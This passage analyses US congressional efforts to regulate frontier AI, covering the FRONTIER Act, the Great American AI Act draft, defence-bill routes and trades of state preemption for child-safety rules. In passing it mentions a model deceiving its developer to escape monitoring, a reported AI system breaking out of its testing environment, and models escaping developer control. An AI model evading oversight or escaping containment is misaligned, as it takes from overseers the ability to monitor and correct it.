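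The steering committee must prepare a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across any task (DefenseScoop, 2025). It must report by 31 January 2027. Congress has thus accepted that the Pentagon should plan for such systems.

The same law has a section on testing and assessing AI models. Apollo Research (2025), a company that tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, welcomed this section as close to its own priorities. Tech Policy Press described the law's guardrails on AI as very limited.

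LawAI is more hopeful about the defence bill. It points out that the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War, began as a proposed amendment to a defence bill. That is a good precedent for spending public money on a catastrophic risk, but a weaker one for regulating private companies that object.

One drawback of this route is that provisions get less debate. In the House, an amendment to the 2027 bill got up to 10 minutes of debate if considered on its own, and amendments considered as a group shared up to 40, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. Few members can learn what an audit of a frontier model involves in that time, so few would understand an audit provision well enough to defend it in December.

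Late removal does more harm to a contested measure. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was able to pass on its own a few months later, but the AI Safety Institute bill could not while Cruz opposed it. To avoid removal, sponsors may also shorten a provision's duration or confine it to one department, until it no longer does what they wanted.

Congress could regulate AI developers through military contracts, which fall within the defence committees' jurisdiction. S. 4656, a bill on military AI before the U.S. Congress, defines a class of contractors that supply frontier models to the Defense Department. Congress could require such contractors to accept audits or report incidents as a condition of sale, much as it has used earlier defence bills to bar the government from buying Huawei equipment. A developer could avoid these duties by turning down military work, and the duties might not cover models it uses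 only internally.

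## Frontier rules inside broad AI bills in Congress

Must-pass bills have put few duties on AI companies, so members of Congress who want such duties have also written bills devoted to AI. Senator Blackburn released a broad draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, in March 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released another, the Great American AI Act, in June. Both drafts combine frontier rules with other subjects, but those subjects are very different.

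### What each draft adds to the frontier rules

Most of the provisions Blackburn added would create legal obligations, and her rules on children, digital replicas, copyright and liability have both committed supporters and committed opponents.

Obernolte and Trahan mostly added grants, studies and statistics to their frontier rules. Their draft is 269 pages long, according to Roll Call. *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, divides it into titles on frontier governance, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The workforce title has 22 of the 45 sections. It would pay for AI teaching in schools, add questions about AI to federal surveys and hold forecasting competitions. Its main requirement for employers is that they disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass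 layoff and estimate the share of job losses it caused. The cybersecurity title would extend to 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without worrying about antitrust law. The research title would establish a national AI research resource, as the CREATE AI Act would have done in 2024.

These additions would attract little opposition and little active support. The draft also lacked a child-safety title, so it corresponds to the package in the three-bloc example that combines audits and preemption without child safety. That package fails because blocs A and B both dislike it. The example's numbers were invented, but the draft's actual critics came from the same two sides.

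The drafts also differ on the frontier rules. Blackburn would give the Department of Energy direct access to developers' models, while Obernolte and Trahan would rely on private auditors under a federal licence.

### The frontier title, step by step

The draft covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Unlike state frontier laws, which have no revenue test for their lower tier, the draft would exempt a small company that trained a very large model. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, except that the deaths or damage need not come from a single incident.

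The duties to publish and report closely follow California's SB 53, in places almost word for word (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, and every covered developer would have to publish a report with each new frontier model, describing the model's intended uses, the risks assessed and the steps taken to reduce them. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as in California, but to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center would become a regulator, with an authorised budget of $100 million a year for three years.

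The bill defines an incident differently from California's law. Developers would have to report some events that harmed nobody, but the definition omits cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include.

The audits go well beyond California's law. Each large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the Center, within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would check whether the developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough to control catastrophic risk. It would see unredacted documents and report to the Center, which could order extra audits after an incident. The draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, which would leave the threat of losing their licence as their main reason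 to be careful.

Violations could cost up to $1 million each, each day counted as a new violation, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop them. But Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, found a gap in enforcement. The Center could fine a developer for failing to hire an auditor or open its records. If the auditor then judged the developer's safeguards inadequate, the draft didn't clearly require the developer to improve them.

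Bullock also thought the whistleblower section was too weak. It protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, but state laws already protect those employees. An employee who warned the government about a serious danger that broke no law would have had no new protection.

### Who objected, and to what

Trahan had met resistance to preemption before the draft came out. Bullock reports that the House Democrats' AI commission then said the bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

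The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal" that took away the states' tools, according to Gizmodo. It said the bill did nothing about discrimination by algorithms, consumer fraud, young people's mental health, AI companions or deepfakes. The complaint about fraud was overstated, because the draft would raise federal penalties for fraud committed with AI. Public Citizen was right about most of the other subjects, although the draft would leave states free to regulate how companies use and deploy AI.

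The unions that Tech Times counted among the opponents had little to gain from the workforce title, which would carefully measure job losses and commission a study of aid for displaced workers but wouldn't provide any aid.

One AI safety group told Roll Call that the frontier title did too little, while others liked the title but objected to losing state laws in exchange.

Industry had mixed reasons for supporting the draft. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Public Citizen said Big Tech was "celebrating" the draft, but its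 three-year freeze on development laws was much shorter than the ten-year moratorium of 2025, and large developers would have had to accept twice-yearly audits in return.

### Whether the frontier rules were worth the price

Although Bullock admired the frontier title, he concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good.

Bullock valued the frontier title mainly because the federal government can write and enforce technical rules that states can't. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and generally. Under the title, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard. Illinois requires audits, but developers choose and pay the auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors there to compete by being easy on their clients, whereas a federal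 regulator could revoke the licences of auditors who did so.

Bullock contrasted this with the draft's ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, which the draft defined to include fine-tuning a model and testing it before release. He expected judges to consider what a state law does in practice, whatever its stated subject. The Supreme Court did so in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which concerned a California ban on selling certain meat. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect did so.

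A chatbot law could fail for the same reason if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thought the draft might displace child-safety laws such as Idaho's, and would almost certainly displace a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He worried more about laws states hadn't written yet. If AI became more dangerous between 2027 and 2029, states would probably want to pass stronger rules, and the freeze would stop them.

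That part of the argument depends on a forecast of when the worst dangers will arrive. The freeze would have ended after three years while the federal rules remained, so someone who expects them in the 2030s could reasonably have accepted the draft. Bullock, however, thinks AI could raise extremely serious security problems within two years. He also concedes that the Commerce Department might enforce the new rules badly, which would make the exchange worse.

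Bullock's political objection was that the draft put popular child-safety laws at risk and offered their supporters no federal child-safety rules in return. He said he would accept federal rules on catastrophic risk that displaced only state rules on catastrophic risk, an exchange similar to the one in the 2016 chemical law.

The sponsors defended the freeze as narrow. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said it preserved the ability of states and parents to protect children, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Bullock doubted that a court would read it that way and suggested that the sponsors clarify the text if they meant that. Trahan's office told him it was open to fixing the whistleblower and audit sections. Seven weeks later, the sponsors gave their fullest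 response in a new bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and the four other members who had supported the draft introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill contains a revised version of the draft's frontier title and omits the titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The table compares the draft's frontier title with the new bill.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
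|---|---|---|
| Who must report on new models | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $50 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue |
| Who must publish a framework | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Audit of compliance | Licensed auditor, every six months | Independent auditor, every year |
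| Assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | All large developers, every six months | Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, continuously |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | Court injunction after a violation | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Highest daily penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
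| State laws displaced | Any law specifically regulating AI development | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |

The revision strengthened some duties and weakened others. A start-up that spends billions on AI before earning much would now need a framework. But the draft would have required a full assessment of safeguards from a developer with $2 billion in revenue, while the revision would require only a yearly check that the developer was following its own framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law.

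The bill gives auditors a better reason to be strict. The government would have to revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor had verified a model that turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored.

The emergency power is the largest addition. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only after a new finding. An auditor who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Developers could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and they could then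 go to court.

Companies might welcome the part of the FRONTIER Act that would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June the Trump administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock thought the legal basis questionable and noted that the company had no due process.

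On preemption, the sponsors moved close to the exchange Bullock had proposed. The bill protects state laws on minors and on the use of AI, and its summary says it is meant to preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The wording is still unclear, because a ban on "new" obligations might be read as leaving existing ones in force.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that preemption would start immediately and never expire, whereas the federal audit market would take years to develop. The immediate start matters more because developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. If the bill did cancel the state laws, companies could go for months without a legal duty to have one. ARI also objects to letting developers make the initial decision to release a risky model by weighing its benefits against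 the danger. It notes that the bill drops the draft's whistleblower protections, even though critics of the draft had asked for stronger ones.

### Two proposals for a federal floor

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let states keep or pass laws that protect people more than the federal one. She promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, but it had not appeared by the end of the month. A floor would answer ARI's main complaint and much of Bullock's. It is unclear whether Obernolte accepts a floor, since he had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption.

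The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Maloy said that outsiders would check the companies' work and that Utah and other states could set their own safeguards. Her support shows that a federal floor can attract at least one Republican, from a state whose legislators have been writing their own frontier bills.

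The SAFE AI Act is also a frontier bill without child-safety or workforce titles. Its sponsors haven't published a full text either, so nobody can yet compare its audits or thresholds with Trahan's. The two groups aren't necessarily rivals, since Trahan and Beyer had led a joint appeal to House leaders in September, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

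### What separation changed

Support from policy groups grew between June and July. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Bullock calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode's general counsel found it "meaningfully better" than the draft, and Anton Leicht thought it "worth going for". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which had opposed Blackburn's broader draft, praised the FRONTIER Act for regulating only a handful of companies.

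A sponsor's press release naturally leaves out critics, but even some of those it quotes had reservations. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The release doesn't quote CCIA or any union or consumer organisation, so the bill had not visibly won over the draft's critics on the left or the industry's main advocates of preemption.

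Removing the other titles may explain little of the new support, because the sponsors also narrowed preemption, rewrote the audit provisions and added emergency orders at the same time. AVERI's policy director credited the narrower preemption and stronger audits, and none of the supporters quoted said that the workforce or research titles had put them off. Bullock had called those titles mostly irrelevant to his concerns. The sponsors could have made the same improvements in the broad draft, and he would probably have welcomed them then too.

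Events also changed opinions. Houchin said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment the week the bill was introduced, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). News like that could have won support for either version.

Separating the frontier rules from the broader draft probably helped most by reducing the number of committees involved. The draft would have amended fraud statutes, the law on layoff notices and a cybersecurity act, which belong to different House committees. The FRONTIER Act went to only two, Energy and Commerce and the Science Committee. Trahan's office says the act came from the "Commerce-focused portions" of the draft, which suggests that the sponsors divided the subjects partly along committee lines. This may also explain why the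 whistleblower section was dropped, since employment law belongs to another committee.

In return, the frontier rules lost some possible support. Many companies want Congress to renew the law on sharing information about cyber threats, and universities would benefit from the research resource, so sponsors of a broad bill could have asked both for support. But sponsors had tried this for only seven weeks, with a preemption clause that angered many others. The draft's reception is therefore a poor test of how much support the cyber and research titles could have attracted.

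None of the four proposals has reached a vote. Nine organisations had praised the FRONTIER Act, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed in September that the bill still had only its six original sponsors and had not moved since its referral to committee. Without votes, or at least a committee session where members propose amendments, nobody can tell how many legislators opposed the draft for its breadth, how many opposed only its preemption, and how many would oppose any audit requirement.

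### Prospects in the next Congress

Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House. Trahan sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, and her revision addresses the objection to preemption that many in her party raised. A frontier bill with a federal floor therefore has a fair chance of passing the House.

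The bill will have more trouble in the Senate, where it will probably need 60 votes, and at the White House. President Trump's legislative framework asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and his December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Stan describes a separate Senate draft that paired the power to block unsafe models with preemption of state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has published her own frontier framework. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws.

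A federal floor also gives developers less reason to support a bill, because they would have to follow federal rules and could still face stricter ones in California or New York. States might regulate less once a strong federal programme existed, as they did with coolants, but developers can't count on that when deciding whether to lobby for the bill.

The most likely compromise would preempt only state rules on catastrophic risk. Preemption would begin only when federal audits are working and would expire after a few years. This would meet AVERI's request and two of ARI's objections, while giving developers a single set of frontier rules for a time. Supporters of a federal floor would have to decide whether an emergency power and federal audits are worth accepting temporary preemption. If they refuse, the bill will probably not become law unless the White House changes its position or two-thirds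 of both chambers vote to override a veto.

The separate bill could still end up in a package. Critics have spent months finding faults in it, so its sponsors could offer a tested text to leaders assembling a wider AI bill. They would then face the same problem the draft did, because the White House has been seeking preemption in exchange for child-safety rules, and a package built around that exchange could pass without the audits.

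## Trading state AI laws for child-safety and deepfake laws

The technology industry badly wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, but bills and drafts to do so keep failing. Supporters of preemption have therefore begun to offer something popular in exchange, usually federal rules on children's safety or deepfakes. Such a deal can preempt state frontier laws even when the federal bill contains nothing on catastrophic risk. In the three-bloc example, this is the deal between B and C, which left A worse off than if nobody had proposed anything.

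By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the proposals below.

| Attempt | What supporters offered | State laws they would spare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | No federal rules | Child-safety laws, in a late compromise | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Nothing settled | Nothing settled | Leaders left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | A promise of later federal protections | Laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI | Stands, but cannot repeal a state law |
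| White House framework, March 2026 | Age checks, tools for parents, a rule on digital replicas | General laws on children, fraud and consumers | A recommendation to Congress |
| Senate talks, June 2026 | Kids Online Safety Act, NO FAKES Act, app-store age checks | Accounts differ | No law |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care, power to block models | Not known | No text by mid-September |
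| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Outside evaluations, court orders to block models | Laws on child safety and civil rights, among others | Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |

### The first exemption for children

The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from passing or enforcing AI laws for ten years. Governors, consumer advocates and child-safety groups warned that it would wipe out state protections before Congress had replaced them, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*.

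Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then worked out a compromise that exempted state child-safety laws but had no similar exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. Blackburn later abandoned it, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the whole moratorium. If child-safety groups and their Senate allies had cared only about their own laws, the compromise should have split the opposition.

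That margin overstates the opposition. At least one of the two senators who wrote the compromise must have voted to remove the moratorium, and senators who could see that it would lose had little reason to go on record supporting it. But the vote mattered for frontier rules, because California enacted SB 53 less than three months later and could not have enforced it under the moratorium.

The moratorium needed only a simple majority in the Senate because it was part of a reconciliation bill. An ordinary bill would also need the votes of seven Democratic senators, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026). This helps explain why later proposals offered more in return.

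Republicans tried again before anyone had settled on an offer. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that they were again circulating preemption language, which they hoped to add to the annual defence bill. Several Republican governors objected. According to PYMNTS, Republican leaders gave up in order to hold their narrow majority together. Child-safety groups can't take all the credit for this defeat, because the governors had their own reasons for wanting to keep state powers.

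### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, days after negotiators left preemption out of the defence bill, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directs two of his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The advisers may not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or state governments' own use of AI, and they may exempt other topics too.

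Frontier laws are not on the list. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes a leaked passage from an earlier version of the order that called SB 53, a frontier law, "complex and burdensome" and dismissed the catastrophic-risk concerns behind it as "purely speculative". The signed order dropped the passage and criticised only a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

Even so, several parts of the order could affect frontier laws, because those laws work mainly by making developers publish and report information. The order directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing developers to disclose information. It also directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state standards.

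The exemption for children limits only what the advisers may propose to Congress. The order also creates a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatens to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the Commerce Department considers onerous. Neither measure exempts child-safety laws, so a state could in principle lose money over a child-safety chatbot law that the advisers' proposal would have to leave in place.

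Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

### What the White House offered in 2026

In March 2026, White House officials and House Republican leaders spent a week discussing how to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, PYMNTS reports. To win over Blackburn, they considered including the NO FAKES Act, which would make people and companies liable for deepfakes made without the subject's consent. Representative Ted Lieu, who chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, doubted the effort would succeed, saying the White House had made no attempt to engage with Democrats.

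The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March. For children, it proposed privacy protections, age verification and tools for parents, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also suggested a federal rule against unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody and other expressive works.

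In return, Congress would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", a phrase Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) quotes from the framework. According to the law firm Proskauer, these would include laws regulating how companies develop AI, and laws against using AI for something that would be legal without it. States also could not penalise developers when other people use their models unlawfully. This matters for catastrophic risk because one of the main fears is that a customer will use a model to build a weapon.

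States would keep their general powers to protect children and consumers and to prevent fraud. A law against child abuse would clearly be safe. A law written specifically for AI companions is a harder case because it singles out AI. States could not defend frontier laws this way, because those laws regulate AI development itself. The December order let the President's advisers exempt additional topics, but three months later they had not exempted frontier laws.

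By June, Blackburn was leading the Senate side of the talks. The package could include the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and the App Store Accountability Act, which would require app stores to do more to check users' ages. White House offices, including the first lady's, met with child-safety groups and reportedly expressed support for the children's bills, but an official told reporters the administration had no formal position.

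Reports differ on what states would give up. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a three-year block on state AI regulation. According to Biometric Update, Blackburn's office told reporters that the package would displace only state AI laws on the subjects it covers. The three-year block would probably suspend SB 53, while the narrower preemption would leave it in force if the package had no title on frontier AI.

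The people making the offer also couldn't guarantee they would deliver it. House committee staff were discussing a children's package that would probably leave out both the duty of care and age verification. *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (Miller, 2026) reports that the House had passed a bipartisan package on online child safety by mid-July. If child-safety rules become law without AI preemption, supporters of preemption will lose their most popular offer.

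### What an exemption protects

Congress can write preemption in two basic ways. It can displace state laws only on the subjects that the federal bill regulates, as Blackburn's office described, or it can displace a broad category, such as laws on AI development, and list exemptions. The table applies each method to two kinds of state law.

| Federal bill | State frontier law | State child-safety law |
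|---|---|---|
| Displaces laws on its own subjects, and covers only child safety | Survives | Falls |
| Displaces laws on its own subjects, and covers only frontier risk | Falls | Survives |
| Displaces laws on its own subjects, and covers both | Falls | Falls |
| Displaces all laws on AI development except those on child safety, and has no frontier title | Falls, with no federal replacement | Survives |

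The bills in the first and last rows have opposite results, although people could describe either as trading preemption for child safety. Child-safety groups would lose their own state laws under the first bill, so they would have to decide whether the federal rules were better. They would keep those laws under the last bill, and only AI safety groups would lose theirs. AI safety groups should therefore worry most about bills that let states keep their child-safety laws.

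If a bill preempts state laws only on the subjects it covers, a weak frontier title can be worse for supporters of frontier rules than none. Suppose negotiators had added one weak frontier clause to the June package, perhaps a duty to publish a short annual statement about catastrophic risk. Supporters might have welcomed it as a first step, but it would have made catastrophic risk one of the package's subjects. SB 53's requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports could then have been preempted, with nothing comparable to replace them.

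How much state law a federal bill would preempt depends on how the bill defines the subject it covers. If the subject is "catastrophic risk from AI", all of SB 53 could be preempted. If the bill preempts only state duties that match a federal duty, parts of SB 53 would survive. For example, SB 53 protects employees who report specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the law. If the federal bill had no whistleblower section, that protection would survive under the matching-duty rule but might be preempted under the broader definition.

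It can also be unclear which state laws an exemption covers. In September 2026 California enacted Adam's Law, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to maintain crisis protocols and undergo outside child-safety audits (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If a federal bill preempted state laws on AI audits but exempted state laws on children, judges would have to decide which clause governs a child-safety audit of a chatbot, unless the bill specified it.

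### Offers that include frontier rules

In the Senate draft that surfaced in September 2026, supporters of preemption changed their offer to federal frontier rules in place of state ones. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty of care is separate from the one in the Kids Online Safety Act, which concerns harm to minors. Stan reports that the government could block a model it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

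Senate majority leader John Thune, Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were running the talks. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts who would test and verify their models. Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. That is narrower than SB 53, which also covers cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. If Congress adopted Cruz's scope and still displaced every state frontier law, nobody would regulate the other dangers.

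This bill competed with child-safety legislation for time as well as support. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation.

The prospects were poor even while AI accidents were in the news. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the President still opposed regulation. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, who was promoting his own bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, said in Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that passing an AI bill before the midterms "would be impossible", and probably also in the session after them. Lau and colleagues recount that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. On 29 September the President and the heads of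 six technology companies signed an accord that included outside audits, but Congress had no part in it.

Anthropic had its own proposal. In June it said that Congress should not preempt state laws unless it enacted a federal law at least as strong as the framework the company was publishing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had been showing to congressional offices.

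Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would displace state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. In practice, it would displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the FRONTIER Act draws a similar line between frontier and child-safety laws. The disagreement was mostly about what the country would get in return for displacing the state frontier laws.

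Independent evaluators would examine developers' models. These evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's law. The court would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider possible harm to the public if the model stayed available.

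The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Florida was already trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen the rules if they proved too weak. But Hashim thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

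Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his response. Cimino said that states should keep an important role in setting evaluator standards and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Only a month earlier, California had created a system for certifying independent evaluators, which the leaked wording would probably have displaced.

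Cimino also said that Anthropic had always wanted preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that this draft did not set one. The draft, at least as leaked, fails that test because it would replace state audit and reporting laws with a federal regime that only Congress could update.

### The case for one national rule

The best argument for national frontier rules is that a company trains a frontier model once and releases it across the country, so a strict law in California affects users in Tennessee, who cannot vote for California's legislators. The December order objects to state laws that regulate beyond state borders, and the White House framework calls AI development inherently interstate. This argument doesn't depend on the administration's dislike of regulation. If a model could help someone cause a pandemic, the decision about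 whether to stop it affects the whole country.

State frontier laws may also diverge. The early ones required companies to publish similar frameworks, so a company could comply with each using much the same document. Illinois has since required audits, and California has begun to certify evaluators. If ten states each license their own auditors, developers could spend a lot of time satisfying different officials about the same model, and some of that time would be their safety staff's. In an announcement carried by Capitol Releases, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors gave a similar reason for a uniform standard on transparency, auditing and reporting.

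Other arguments for preemption apply poorly to frontier laws. The order says that fifty sets of rules make compliance especially hard for start-ups, which is a serious concern for state laws on hiring software or chatbots, since small companies make these products. But SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues, and training a model large enough to be covered at all is expensive. The order also claims that states are forcing ideological bias into AI, citing Colorado's discrimination law, but a duty to report that a model escaped its testing environment is unrelated to ideological bias.

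Cimino compared preemption in AI with nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, where federal law also limits what states can do. The comparison supports a national rule, but in both fields states gave up authority to a federal regulator that decides whether a reactor may operate or a device may be sold. In the June talks, states might instead have given up authority over catastrophic risk in return for age checks in app stores. Someone convinced by the argument for national frontier rules should support replacing state frontier rules with federal ones, but has no particular reason to support blocking them without a federal replacement.

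The political argument for preemption is stronger. Cimino said some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing any AI law that doesn't limit state or federal regulation. If their votes decide the outcome, insisting on a federal floor could leave the country with no federal frontier rules, and so without the technical standards and enforcement that Bullock valued in a federal law.

### Whether child-safety groups protect frontier laws

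On a hopeful reading of this history, child-safety groups have protected every state AI law by opposing preemption as a whole, and frontier laws have benefited from the popularity of child-safety laws. On a less hopeful reading, supporters of preemption have learned to exempt child-safety laws, and frontier laws will lose their protection once the exemptions are good enough to satisfy child-safety groups.

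The votes so far favour the hopeful reading. The Blackburn–Cruz compromise is the closest to a test, because it exempted child-safety laws and its opponents did not drop their opposition. Common Sense Media and other children's groups still opposed weak federal standards in September 2026, after seeing the order, the framework and the June offer. That month they signed the letter asking for audits and a federal floor.

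However, the exemption in the 2025 compromise came late and was attached to a moratorium that gave children no new federal protection. Nobody has yet voted on a bill that spares state child-safety laws, adds strong federal ones and displaces state frontier laws. In the three-bloc example, B stays with A only if B loses enough from preemption, and a reliable exemption could easily reduce that loss. The drafts have moved in this direction. The order, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all spare laws on children in some form, but none spares state frontier laws.

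The critics of Anthropic's draft whom Hashim quotes specialise in AI policy, and none speaks for a child-safety organisation. One would expect this if groups mainly defend the laws they worked for. But it is weak evidence of what might follow, because Hashim was writing for an AI newsletter and the draft was only a few days old.

Some state officials also defend frontier laws, but they care less about what the laws cover than about keeping state power. In June 2026 more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove preemption from the Great American AI Act, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Republican governors had also resisted the attempt to preempt state laws through the defence bill. An exemption for child-safety laws does little to satisfy these officials, so they may be more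 dependable allies than child-safety groups if Congress offers a generous one. However, they would object just as much to a strong federal frontier law that barred states from setting stricter rules.

Frontier advocates would depend less on both groups if every preemption clause kept state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, as AVERI wanted the FRONTIER Act to do. Members who support preemption to get one good national rule could accept this condition, but those who mainly want fewer rules could not, so a refusal would at least show why a member supports preemption.

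State legislators could also put frontier and child-safety duties in the same statute and hope that an exemption for "child safety laws" covers all of it. Judges would probably examine each duty separately, and a plan for preventing biological attacks is hard to describe as child protection. The combined statute may get more protection from politics than from the exemption, since members of Congress would have to explain why they were overriding part of a law that parents had campaigned for.

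## Frontier-only and mixed bills in the states

Congress has never voted on a frontier bill, but several state legislatures have. Some of their bills dealt only with frontier models, and others added rules on children, chatbots or employment. The table lists the main cases.

| Bill | Contents | Main supporters | Outcome | Fate of the frontier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
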